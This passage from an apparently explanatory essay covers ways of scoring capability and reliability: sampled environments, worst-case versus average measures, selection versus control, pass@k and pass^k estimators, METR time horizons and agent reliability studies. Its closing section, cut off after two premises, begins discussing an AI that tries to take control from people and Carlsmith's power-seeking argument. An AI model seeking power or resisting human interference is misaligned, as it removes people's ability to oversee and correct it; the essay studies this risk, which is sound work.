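Nobody can compute universal intelligence exactly, because no program can find K(μ) for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid computing it by generating environments at random. They write random programs in BF, a language with only eight symbols, to which they add an instruction that produces randomness. Longer programs are exponentially less likely to come up, so the sampling itself supplies the weights. Each agent then has one trial in each sampled environment, and its score is its average total reward:

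estimated score = (1/N) · Σ (reward in environment i), for i from 1 to N

Legg and Veness use the first bit of each program to decide whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. They discard programs that run too long because they can't tell whether those programs would ever finish.

Most of the agents were tested on 10,000 programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds of interaction, they ranked in the expected order, with an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action scoring lowest and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scoring highest. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because it learns slowly. Trial length is therefore another condition that can change the ranking.

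Small changes to the BF machine, such as using more symbols or swapping the order of its outputs, made little difference to the results. This is some evidence against the worry about reference machines, although these are all close variants of one machine. The sample also contains many very simple environments, since almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that those with fewer than five symbols weren't very interesting.

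With one trial per environment, the average score mixes chance variation between trials with differences between environments. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, an agent with a 10% chance of failing in any environment averages about 0.9, and so does one that always fails in a tenth of the environments. Trying again after a failure usually helps the first agent but never the second. Repeating trials within each environment would distinguish them.

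### Average or worst case

The critic who proposed scoring a system by its worst outcome over a set of starting states also suggested using the average outcome over those states instead, which can give a completely different result.

Suppose again that a run in the eight-state world is equally likely to start in any state. System A reaches X7 from every start except X0, where it gets stuck. System B always reaches X4.

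| System | Ends in, from X0 | Ends in, from X1 to X7 | Mean utility | Minimum utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X0 | X7 | 6.125 | 0 |
| B | X4 | X4 | 4 | 4 |

A has the higher mean and B has the higher minimum. Converting each outcome to bits doesn't change this, since A averages 2.625 bits with a minimum of 0, while B scores 1 bit on both. The mean depends on how often runs start in X0. If more than 3/7 of runs (about 43%) start there, B has the higher mean too. The minimum doesn't depend on these probabilities, so it is useful when nobody knows them or when an opponent can choose the starting state.

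But the minimum depends heavily on which starts are on the list. If the scorer adds a start from which every system ends in X0, such as one where the boat has already sunk, A and B both have a minimum of zero. Dominitz and Manski describe a criterion that avoids this, called minimax regret. A system's regret from a given start is the gap between its result and the best result any available system would have achieved from there. Under this criterion, the best system is the one whose largest regret is smallest. With only A and B available, A's largest regret is 4, from X0, and B's is 3, from every other start, so B ranks higher. Adding a start from which both end in X0 doesn't change this ranking, because both have zero regret there.

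Minimax regret is less cautious than the minimum. If B always reached X3 instead, its minimum of 3 would still be better than A's minimum of 0, but B's largest regret would be 4 and A's would be 3, so minimax regret would rank A higher.

Neither criterion works over the enormous range of environments in Legg and Hutter's formula. One of those environments gives no reward for any action, so every agent's minimum is zero. Others give full reward only to an agent whose first actions match a particular password. For any agent, some password is so long that it has almost no chance of entering it, although an agent built for that environment would enter it immediately. The largest regret therefore approaches 1 for every agent. Using a worst case requires choosing a smaller set of environments and justifying that choice, although averaging over the full set also requires weights that are hard to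 justify.

Taking the minimum over chance events within a run is usually too strict, because almost any real system has some tiny probability of disaster. A scorer can instead average over chance events, such as gusts of wind, for each starting state and then report the lowest average. If a lottery draw happens by chance during the run, the player's score depends on the prizes and the odds, so a bad bet scores low even if the ticket wins. If the state of the drawing machine is part of the starting state, the player gets no credit even for a good bet, because the minimum includes states in which the ticket loses.

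## A lucky selector and a dependable weak controller compared

The two autopilots differ in several ways, so a simpler pair of systems makes it easier to see why the scores disagree. Suppose a task has 1,024 possible outcomes, ranked from 1 (best) to 1,024 (worst), all equally likely under the baseline.

The lucky selector searches a model of the world and always finds the plan that does best in it. In one run out of ten, the model is right and the selector gets the best outcome. In the other nine, the model is so wrong that carrying out the plan amounts to drawing one of the 1,024 outcomes at random. The weak controller steers by feedback and gets the 256th-best outcome every time. A quarter of the outcomes are at least that good, so it always scores 2 bits.

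| Measure | Lucky selector | Weak controller |
|---|---|---|
| Best result it can reach | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| Expected bits | 2.29 | 2 |
| Median | 1.17 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of the top quarter in one run | 0.325 | 1 |
| Chance of the top quarter in all ten of ten runs | about 0.00001 | 1 |
| Chance of the single best outcome at least once in ten runs | 0.65 | 0 |

Random draws from this list average 1.437 bits, so the selector's expected score is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.437 = 2.29 bits. More than half of that comes from the runs in which its search achieves nothing.

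The selector reaches the top quarter whenever its model is right, and by chance in a quarter of the other runs, so its probability of success in a single run is 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325. It succeeds ten times in a row about once in 76,000 attempts. Its probability of getting the best outcome in a single run is 0.1009, slightly more than the 0.1 probability that its model is right, because a random draw occasionally picks the best outcome too.

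None of these measures uses utilities. If the utilities are evenly spaced, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1,023 for the best, the selector averages about 563 and the controller gets 768. For the selector to match the controller, the best outcome would have to be worth about 3,060, three times as much, with the other utilities unchanged. That could easily be true of a task like opening a safe, where the right combination is worth a great deal and the others nothing.

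### How often the selector has to succeed

The selector's lead in expected bits depends on its hit rate *h*, the share of runs in which its model is right. Its expected bits are 10h + 1.437(1 − h), which equals the controller's 2 bits when *h* is about 0.066. The selector therefore leads if its model is right in one run out of fifteen, but not if it is right in only one out of sixteen. The other measures have very different break-even points.

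| Measure | Hit rate at which the selector draws level |
|---|---|
| Best result it can reach | Ahead even at 0 |
| Expected bits | 0.066 |
| Median | 0.33 |
| Expected utility, with even spacing | 0.50 |
| Tenth percentile | 0.87 |
| Worst result it can reach | 1 |

Even a process that only draws at random can reach the best outcome, so it beats the controller when strength is measured by one outcome. If the measure is reliability across runs, the controller beats even a selector whose model is right 99% of the time.

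### Selection and control

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguished selectors from controllers in his 2019 essay *Selection vs Control*. Yudkowsky's score measures how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities, and Demski argues that this space can be either of two quite different kinds.

Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, is a typical selector. It constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, evaluates it, and tries again. It can construct any candidate in the space, trying one doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A heat-seeking missile is a typical controller. It follows a single path, and each turn affects where it can still go. Its sensors guide it along the way, but the full result is known only when it's too late to change.

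*Control vs Selection*, a later essay that builds on Demski's, gives the example of building a house. Someone who compares several blueprints and builds only the best one is using selection, while someone who starts building and changes the house along the way is using control.

The scorer has to imagine more when measuring a controller than when measuring a selector. A selector's alternatives are candidates it could produce and test, so the scorer can pick one at random and compare it with the selector's output. The missile's target is small only compared with all the places the missile might have gone instead. To say how likely those places were, the scorer has to choose a baseline, as for the boat without its autopilot. Demski therefore considers the measurement fairly objective for selectors and very subjective for controllers. A controller also doesn't need to contain an explicit statement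 of its goal, so the scorer may have to infer the goal too.

### Selectors inside controllers and controllers inside selectors

A chess program is a controller during a game, because each move counts and it can't take any back. But it chooses each move by examining a huge number of possible continuations and picking the most promising one, which is selection. *Selection vs Control* observes that the most powerful controllers people know how to build work this way.

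Such a system has two scores, which can differ widely. The lucky selector always finds the best of the 1,024 outcomes in its model, so its search of the model scores 10 bits in every run, but its real-world results average only 2.29 bits. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and the territory, and complains that people who mix up selection and control are confusing the map with the territory. The lucky selector's search is already perfect, so to improve its real-world results it needs a better model, or feedback that lets it correct its course when the model is wrong.

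A selector can also contain a controller. When testing a candidate takes a lot of computing time, a good search algorithm has to choose each test carefully, because it can't recover the time used on a bad choice. Some algorithms model how quality varies across the candidates and use the model to choose what to test next. The search as a whole is selection, but the part that directs it acts as a controller, because it follows a single path and can't undo a step.

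Selection often comes before control, too. Evolution selected the genes that build animals' nervous systems, and engineers train robot controllers by trying out many versions in simulation. In *Introduction to Evolutionary Computing*, Eiben and Smith (2015) describe two ways to manage traffic lights with an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm repeatedly varies a population of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. An engineer can use it to develop a controller on simulated traffic and then install that controller at the crossing, or can run the algorithm at the crossing to work out new green times for every cycle of the lights.

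Demski doesn't formally define the distinction between selection and control, but considers several ways to draw it. One is that selectors resemble offline algorithms, where only the end result matters, and controllers resemble online algorithms, where every intermediate result counts. This fits most of the examples but not natural selection, which is clearly selection even though its candidates are animals that live and die in the real world. Demski also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. This interpretation seems the most useful for scoring, since it explains how a chess program can have one score for the moves it finds and another for the games it wins.

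### Dependable selectors and strong controllers

The selector is lucky and the controller is weak only because the example makes them so. If testing a candidate takes little effort and the tests are accurate, a selector can try all 1,024, output the best, and score 10 bits in every run. A controller with good enough sensors and steering could also reach the best outcome every time, and no measure in either table would then distinguish the two.

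Demski describes how a selector changes as each test requires more resources. At first, it can try every candidate. As the requirement grows, it has to choose its tests more cleverly. When the requirement becomes infinite, it can't test anything and has to output a single candidate that may not be good, which makes it purely a controller. It then has to rely on prior information about the task in place of information from sensors.

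Controllers aren't always dependable either, as the second autopilot's trouble with the island showed. A thermostat with a broken sensor can heat a room all summer. A system is made reliable by feedback only if the feedback contains the right information and arrives in time for the system to act.

### When the selector can try again

The selector's failures matter less if someone can throw them away. Suppose that anyone can recognize the best outcome, that attempts are cheap, and that a failed attempt does no lasting harm. The selector can then keep trying until it succeeds, which takes about ten attempts on average. It needs more than twenty about 12% of the time. Eiben and Smith give a formula for the number of runs, *R*, needed to succeed at least once with probability *z* when each run succeeds with probability *P*:

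R = log(1 − z) / log(1 − P), rounded up

The selector needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of reaching the best outcome at least once and 44 for a 99% chance, while the controller never reaches that outcome in any number of runs.

A few attempts are enough if the goal is only to match the controller. The better of two attempts is in the top quarter 54% of the time. The best of ten is in the top quarter 98% of the time and scores about 8 bits on average.

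All this relies on an accurate check. Suppose the check always accepts the best outcome but also accepts a tenth of the others. The selector then stops sooner, after about five attempts on average, but it has the best outcome only 53% of the time. Allowing more attempts wouldn't help, because the selector stops at the first outcome the check accepts.

Failures must also be reversible. If the ten worst outcomes are permanent and all the others can be undone, the selector has an 8% chance of ending in one of those ten before it reaches the best outcome. If the whole bottom quarter is permanent, that chance rises to 69%. If every outcome is permanent, the selector gets only one attempt and has about a 10% chance of reaching the best outcome.

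When tasks have to succeed in sequence, the result depends on how far back a failure sends the system. Suppose a project has ten stages, each needing an outcome in the top quarter. The controller always finishes in ten attempts.

- If the selector can repeat a failed stage until it succeeds, it needs about 31 attempts in total.
- If any failure sends it back to the first stage, it needs about 113,000.
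- If it gets only one try at each stage, it completes the project about once in 76,000 tries.

These three projects use the same selector and ten stages. Checking and saving the work after each stage helps far more here than a moderate improvement in the selector would. Even if the selector's chance of reaching the top quarter doubled to 0.65, it would complete the one-try project only about 1.3% of the time.

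Sometimes a solution only has to be found once. Once someone has found the combination of a safe, it works every time, no matter how many wrong ones came first. A recording of yesterday's successful rudder movements is much less useful, because today's wind may be different.

The selector also loses its advantage when every attempt counts. *Selection vs Control* uses the multi-armed bandit as an example, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each pull provides information about a machine but also wins or loses money, so the gambler can't keep only the best one. If ten runs of the 1,024-outcome task all count and the utilities are evenly spaced, the selector collects a total utility of about 5,630 and the controller collects 7,680.

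### Mean or best result in algorithm testing

Researchers who test search algorithms have had a similar argument for more than twenty years. Many of these algorithms are stochastic, meaning they make random choices, so two runs on the same problem can end with different solutions. To report an algorithm's performance in a single number, researchers have to choose the mean of the runs, the best run, or something else.

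Eiben and Jelasity (2002) observed that papers nearly always compare averages, although in practice people often run an algorithm many times and use only the best solution. They recommended reporting the best result. In *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, Birattari and Dorigo (2007) set out to refute the main argument for doing so. They objected that other researchers can't reproduce a best result and recommended the mean, according to *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation* (Ivković, Jakobović and Golub, 2016).

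The lucky selector shows why this is a serious objection. If two researchers each run it ten times, there is about a 45% chance that only one of them will see the best outcome. They would then report different best results for the same algorithm, even though neither had made a mistake.

But users who run an algorithm ten times and keep the best solution can't tell from the mean of single runs what they will get. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022) quotes a passage in which Birattari and Dorigo accept that this practice is "perfectly legitimate" and that research methods should take it into account.

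A researcher can reconcile the two positions by treating ten runs followed by a choice of the best as one larger algorithm, repeating the whole procedure many times, and reporting the mean. The mean is reproducible and reflects how the user will actually work. It is about 8 bits for the lucky selector and 2 for the controller. The researcher still has to know how many runs the user can do and whether the user can recognize the best solution.

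For Eiben and Smith, the choice of measure depends on how the algorithm will be used. Planning extensions to a road network is a one-off design problem. The planners can spend months of computing time, run the algorithm repeatedly, and keep the best plan, so bad runs don't matter if others are good. A transport company that needs new routes for its drivers every morning has a repetitive problem. It may have only half an hour, enough for a single run, and needs a reasonably good schedule every day. *Working with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2014), a set of lecture slides based on their book, calls these the design perspective and the production perspective.

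The book illustrates the difference with two algorithms, A and B, each run 50 times on a timetabling problem. A has a slightly higher mean and more consistent results, but six of B's runs beat all of A's. Eiben and Smith recommend A for a hospital that schedules its staff every morning, and B for a university that makes one timetable a year. If six in 50 is B's true rate, ten runs of B would produce at least one timetable that good about 72% of the time.

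They find it strange that so much academic work compares averages, since researchers nearly always have time for more runs. They attribute this to researchers assuming, without discussing it, that people will use the algorithms for repetitive problems.

The comparison also depends on how useful a near miss is. Eiben and Smith describe a "good approximizer", which consistently gets close to the best solution but seldom reaches it, and a "Murphy algorithm", which usually succeeds but fails disastrously when it doesn't. For a timetable, getting close is often good enough. In the logic problem 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula, an attempt that leaves only one clause unsatisfied may be far from a solution. The weak controller is a mediocre approximizer at best, so its perfect consistency would be worthless on a task like this.

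### Quantiles and bad runs

Ivković and colleagues propose using quantiles instead of the mean or the best result. A quantile is the level of quality that a given share of runs reaches. If a single run reaches some level with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs reaches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a level that a tenth of runs reach, the chance that at least one of ten runs reaches it is 0.65. Quantiles are reproducible, given enough runs, and they work equally well for users with one attempt or fifty.

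For the lucky selector, the best tenth of runs reach 10 bits, half reach at least 1.17, and nine-tenths reach at least 0.17. For the controller, all three figures are 2 bits. These figures describe the two systems much better than their nearly equal expected bits do. Ivković and colleagues point out that variation isn't necessarily a fault in a search algorithm. If two algorithms have the same median, the user should prefer the one whose good runs are much better, provided its bad runs are no worse.

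However, a single quantile can exaggerate a small change in hit rate that crosses its cutoff. If the selector's hit rate fell from 0.1 to 0.09, its expected bits would drop by less than 0.1, but the lowest score among the best tenth of its runs would drop from 10 bits to 6.4.

The choice of summary affects conclusions. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* compares seven algorithms on 20 test problems, with 101 runs of each experiment. The mean and the median disagreed on six problems. The study favoured the median on five and left the sixth unresolved as a near tie. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a research network, advises against relying on any single aggregate and recommends looking at the variation between runs.

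For repetitive problems, Eiben and Smith suggest looking at the worst result too. *CVaR-RMD* (2026) uses a less extreme measure in a system that automatically designs search algorithms, choosing between candidates by their average loss in the worst tenth of cases instead of in all cases. Compared with choosing by the mean, this clearly reduced losses in the bad cases and made less difference to the mean loss. By the same standard, the lucky selector does much worse than the controller, averaging 0.08 bits in its worst tenth of runs against the controller's 2.

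A process that chooses between algorithms is itself a selector, and its choice can depend on luck. *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration* (2022) examines tools that try many settings for an algorithm to find the best ones. When these tools test each setting too few times, they can choose a poor setting that got lucky over better ones they have already tried. In some cases this reduced performance by more than 20%, even with a tool that uses statistical tests to decide how many runs each setting needs. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports a related gap in robot-style control tasks, where 25 to 50 trials were enough to come close to the best score but ranking the algorithms reliably took longer.

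## Estimating reliability from a limited number of runs

The example fixes the success rates of the lucky selector and the weak controller in advance. With a real system, the scorer has to estimate the success rate from a limited number of runs.

The number of runs needed to tell the controller from the selector depends on the measure. The controller always reaches the top quarter of outcomes, while the selector does so 32.5% of the time. Three successes in a row are good evidence that the system is not the selector, which would do this only about 3% of the time. Comparing expected bits takes far more runs, because the selector leads by only 0.29 bits and its score varies between 0 and 10 bits from run to run. It takes about 400 runs for that lead to reach twice the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an average.

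### The interval for a success rate

If a system succeeds in a share p̂ of *n* independent runs, an approximate 95% interval for its true success rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in roughly 95% of experiments. The interval is 66% to 94% for 24 successes in 30 runs, and 75% to 85% for 240 successes in 300 runs. Ten times as many runs make the interval only about three times narrower.

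The formula breaks down when there are no failures, because the interval then has zero width. A scorer who saw 30 successes in 30 runs would have to conclude that the system never fails. It is better to ask how high the failure rate could be without making such a record very surprising. With a failure rate of *f*, all *n* runs succeed with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

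The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The same calculation explains why observing a hundred rooms that stayed untidy could not rule out a 3% chance of a room tidying itself.

| Runs | 3/n | Exact upper limit with no failures | Exact upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 1.6% |

These are upper limits, so the true rate may be much lower. But a system can easily complete a short series of runs without failing. One that fails once in fifty runs on average has a 55% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure, and a 0.2% chance of completing 300.

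Three hundred runs without a failure support a claim of 99% reliability (two nines). A claim of 99.999% (five nines) would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, and the scorer has to extrapolate to estimate the rate of much rarer failures.

### Repeating old tasks or adding new ones

The formulas assume that every run has the same chance of success, but tests of AI agents (models that act through software tools) usually repeat each of many different tasks a few times. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, over two sessions. It failed 83 tasks in all eight runs, solved 10 in all eight, and had mixed results on only 35. The two sessions had 103 and 97 successes out of 512 runs each.

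The usual formula gives each session's success rate a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. The variation within tasks implies only 1.01 points, because most tasks have the same outcome every time. The smaller figure is right for predicting another session on the same 128 tasks.

Both figures are too small for predicting performance on new tasks of the same kind. About two-thirds of the variation in the results lies between tasks, and repeating a task does not average it out. If the 128 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is about 3 points. Running 512 different tasks once each would give a more precise estimate for the pool than running 128 tasks four times each, but it would not show which tasks the agent solves only some of the time.

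METR, a research organization that tests AI models, accounts for both kinds of variation. It calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling families of related tasks, then tasks within the families, then attempts at each task (METR, 2026).

### At least one success, or success every time

Two standard summaries for AI agents correspond to the two ways of using the lucky selector. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, which matters if someone can recognize a success and discard the failures. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* tries succeed, which matters if every try counts. For a single task with success rate *p*,

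pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

It is tempting to put the observed success rate into these formulas, but this gives biased estimates. On average, it makes pass^k too high and pass@k too low. If the runs of a task are independent, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives the usual unbiased estimator of pass^k for *y* successes in *n* runs. Applying the same formula to the failures gives one for pass@k:

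pass^k ≈ C(y, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − y, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of different groups of *k* runs that can be chosen from *n*. The estimators count how many of these groups contain only successes or only failures.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, and the scorer wants to estimate pass^3, the chance that three tries all succeed, and pass@3, the chance that at least one of them does. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, 35 contain only successes and one contains only failures. The estimate is therefore 35/120, or 29%, for pass^3 and 119/120, or 99%, for pass@3. Using the observed success rate of 0.7 directly would give 0.7³, or 34%, and 1 − 0.3³, or 97%.

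For a set of tasks, the scorer calculates these estimates for each task and then averages them. Averaging the success rates first can give very different answers, because tasks differ in difficulty.

| Set of tasks | One try | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds half the time | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Half always succeed, half never do | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A third always, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 65% | 35% |

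When tasks differ in success rate, assuming that each has the average rate overstates how much retries help and understates how consistent the agent is. The last row resembles what METR found for GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never succeeded on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Zhao cites a broader figure from METR's data. When a model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

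Some sets of tasks divide less neatly. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models attempted programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Of 699 combinations of a model and a task, only 26 earned full credit every time and 14 earned none every time. This is partly because the benchmark gives partial credit. A scorer needs to repeat the tasks to find out which pattern applies.

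### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google applied both summaries to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts, arranged in families of four closely related variants. They call the chance of succeeding at least once the ceiling and the chance of succeeding consistently the floor. To count towards the floor, a model had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants in a family.

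The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and all five had a ceiling of 100%. Their floors ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Across 12 representative models, ceilings ranged from 98.5% to 100% and floors from 18.6% to 92.4%. A leaderboard based on the ceiling would have scored these models as nearly equal, even though a user would find them very different.

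Much of the drop from 97% to 86% comes from multiplying probabilities. If each answer is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting all four variants right with a single try at each is only 88.5%. The lower score therefore shows how quickly small error rates add up for someone who needs every answer to be right, rather than a separate defect that the single-try score missed.

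The scores also don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so someone who sends a model only text would see a different failure rate.

### Time horizons at different success rates

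METR's best-known measure makes the required success rate explicit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR runs each task six times and fits a curve that relates success to task length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the originals. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

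An 80% horizon is always shorter, and the curve determines by how much. METR's formula is

horizon at success rate p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

Toby Ord proposed a simpler rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), under which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work a task contains, however far it has already got. If this hazard rate is constant, the chance of success decays exponentially with task length, so doubling the length squares the chance. The agent's half-life is then its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

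Under this model, the horizon at success rate *p* is ln p / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. That is about a third of the 50% horizon at 80%, a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%, and each further nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten. Ord suggested that the pattern arises because long tasks consist of many steps, and failing any one step fails the whole task.

The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. It predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Its predictions were worse for later models. A post by tdo in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, and METR's initial estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are from February 2026.

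| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |

At higher success rates, the two curves differ far more. For Claude Opus 4.6, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes, while METR's formula, with β chosen to match the two horizons in the table, implies about nine seconds. Both numbers are calculated from the curves, not measured. METR declines to report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

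Several analyses then fitted curves in which the hazard could change with task length. According to Zhao, they found that the hazard falls as tasks get longer, and Ord concluded in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all.

But a falling hazard in the combined data doesn't mean that the hazard falls within any one task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Every task has a constant hazard, but the combined curve has a 50% horizon of about three hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes. A single constant hazard with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The combined hazard falls because easy tasks account for more of the successes as tasks get longer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that no curve of the kind METR fits can rule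 out even a hazard that *rises* within each task.

Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. This remains true after averaging over tasks, provided that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of hazards. The horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four should then be four times shorter than the horizon for a single run. An analysis that Zhao cites found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which points towards a rising hazard.

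Zhao's results are mixed. Zhao could reject a constant or falling hazard for the five most capable models in METR's older data, even when comparing only runs from different batches, and for three of five models in the newer data. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed doing, Zhao could not reject it for any of the ten models. No model in either dataset showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. The hazard may also only appear to rise, because a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI. Ord's model therefore overestimates 80% horizons, but it remains unclear whether the hazard is constant within a task.

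Even the 50% time horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a revised estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

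Another problem affects horizons below half an hour, as many 80% horizons were until recently. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so a small change in the success rate can change a horizon in that range by a lot.

### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Success rates on fixed tasks don't show how an agent performs when conditions change or whether a user can tell when it has failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, measured these separately for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each.

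- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs give the same result. A task with an observed success rate of p̂ scores (2p̂ − 1)², which is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half succeed.
- **Robustness** is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when the researchers reword the instructions, change data formats or make a fifth of its tool calls fail.
- **Predictability** is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the two, with a success counting as 1 and a failure as 0.

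Overall reliability, the average of the three, improved slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The customer-service tasks showed moderate gains and the research tasks hardly any. The models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many still had trouble with reworded requests. Newer models stated more accurate levels of confidence, but on the research tasks they were no better than older ones at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures.

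Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is partly due to how consistency is defined. An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score, and if it improves enough to succeed half the time, its score drops to zero. Using only five runs per task also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average because of chance variation.

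Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow, since they used two benchmarks and one software setup for each. They also minimized the models' randomness where they could, which may make the agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. Their results support measuring the three properties separately, since one can improve while another stays the same. However, the small overall gain depends on how they defined and weighted the scores.

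### How the estimates go wrong

A benchmark score can reflect the best of several tries without making that obvious. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, counts a question as correct if any of three tries is correct, so a model that is right half the time on every question would score 87.5%. This is a legitimate pass@3 score, but someone who asks once and can't check the answer will get a correct answer only half the time.

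Even an honestly reported average applies only to the conditions of the test. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the staff of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios may exaggerate the problem. For example, if more than a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible, no model can succeed on 80% of them at any length. But the gaps are much larger than the statistical error of either measurement, and more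 runs of the original tasks would not close them.

Runs can also share a cause of failure. Suppose a scorer tests an agent 30 times in each of ten environments and sees no failures. If failures occur at random, the 300 runs put the failure rate at no more than about 1%. If the agent instead always fails in certain environments and never in others, the scorer has only ten independent observations, and the agent could fail in as many as 26% of environments. The scorer therefore needs to know how much of the error repeats from run to run and how much varies.

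Different models can share failures too. In *AutoformBench* (2026), nine models translated advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. All nine succeeded on 129 of the 341 tasks, and all nine failed on 59. If their failures were independent, the models would have needed success rates of about 90% to all succeed on 129 tasks, and at those rates there would have been practically no tasks on which all nine failed.

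Backup copies improve reliability less when they fail together. If three copies each fail independently 1% of the time, a majority of them fails about three times in 10,000. If they all fail on the same inputs, the majority fails 1% of the time, as often as a single copy.

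## Risk arguments that need reliable steering

An AI that tried to take control from people would face many obstacles, including some that people created on purpose. The argument that it would succeed therefore depends on how reliably it overcomes obstacles, and a single improbable achievement can't establish that reliability.

### Acquiring resources and resisting interference

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It consists of six claims about the world by 2070:

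1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
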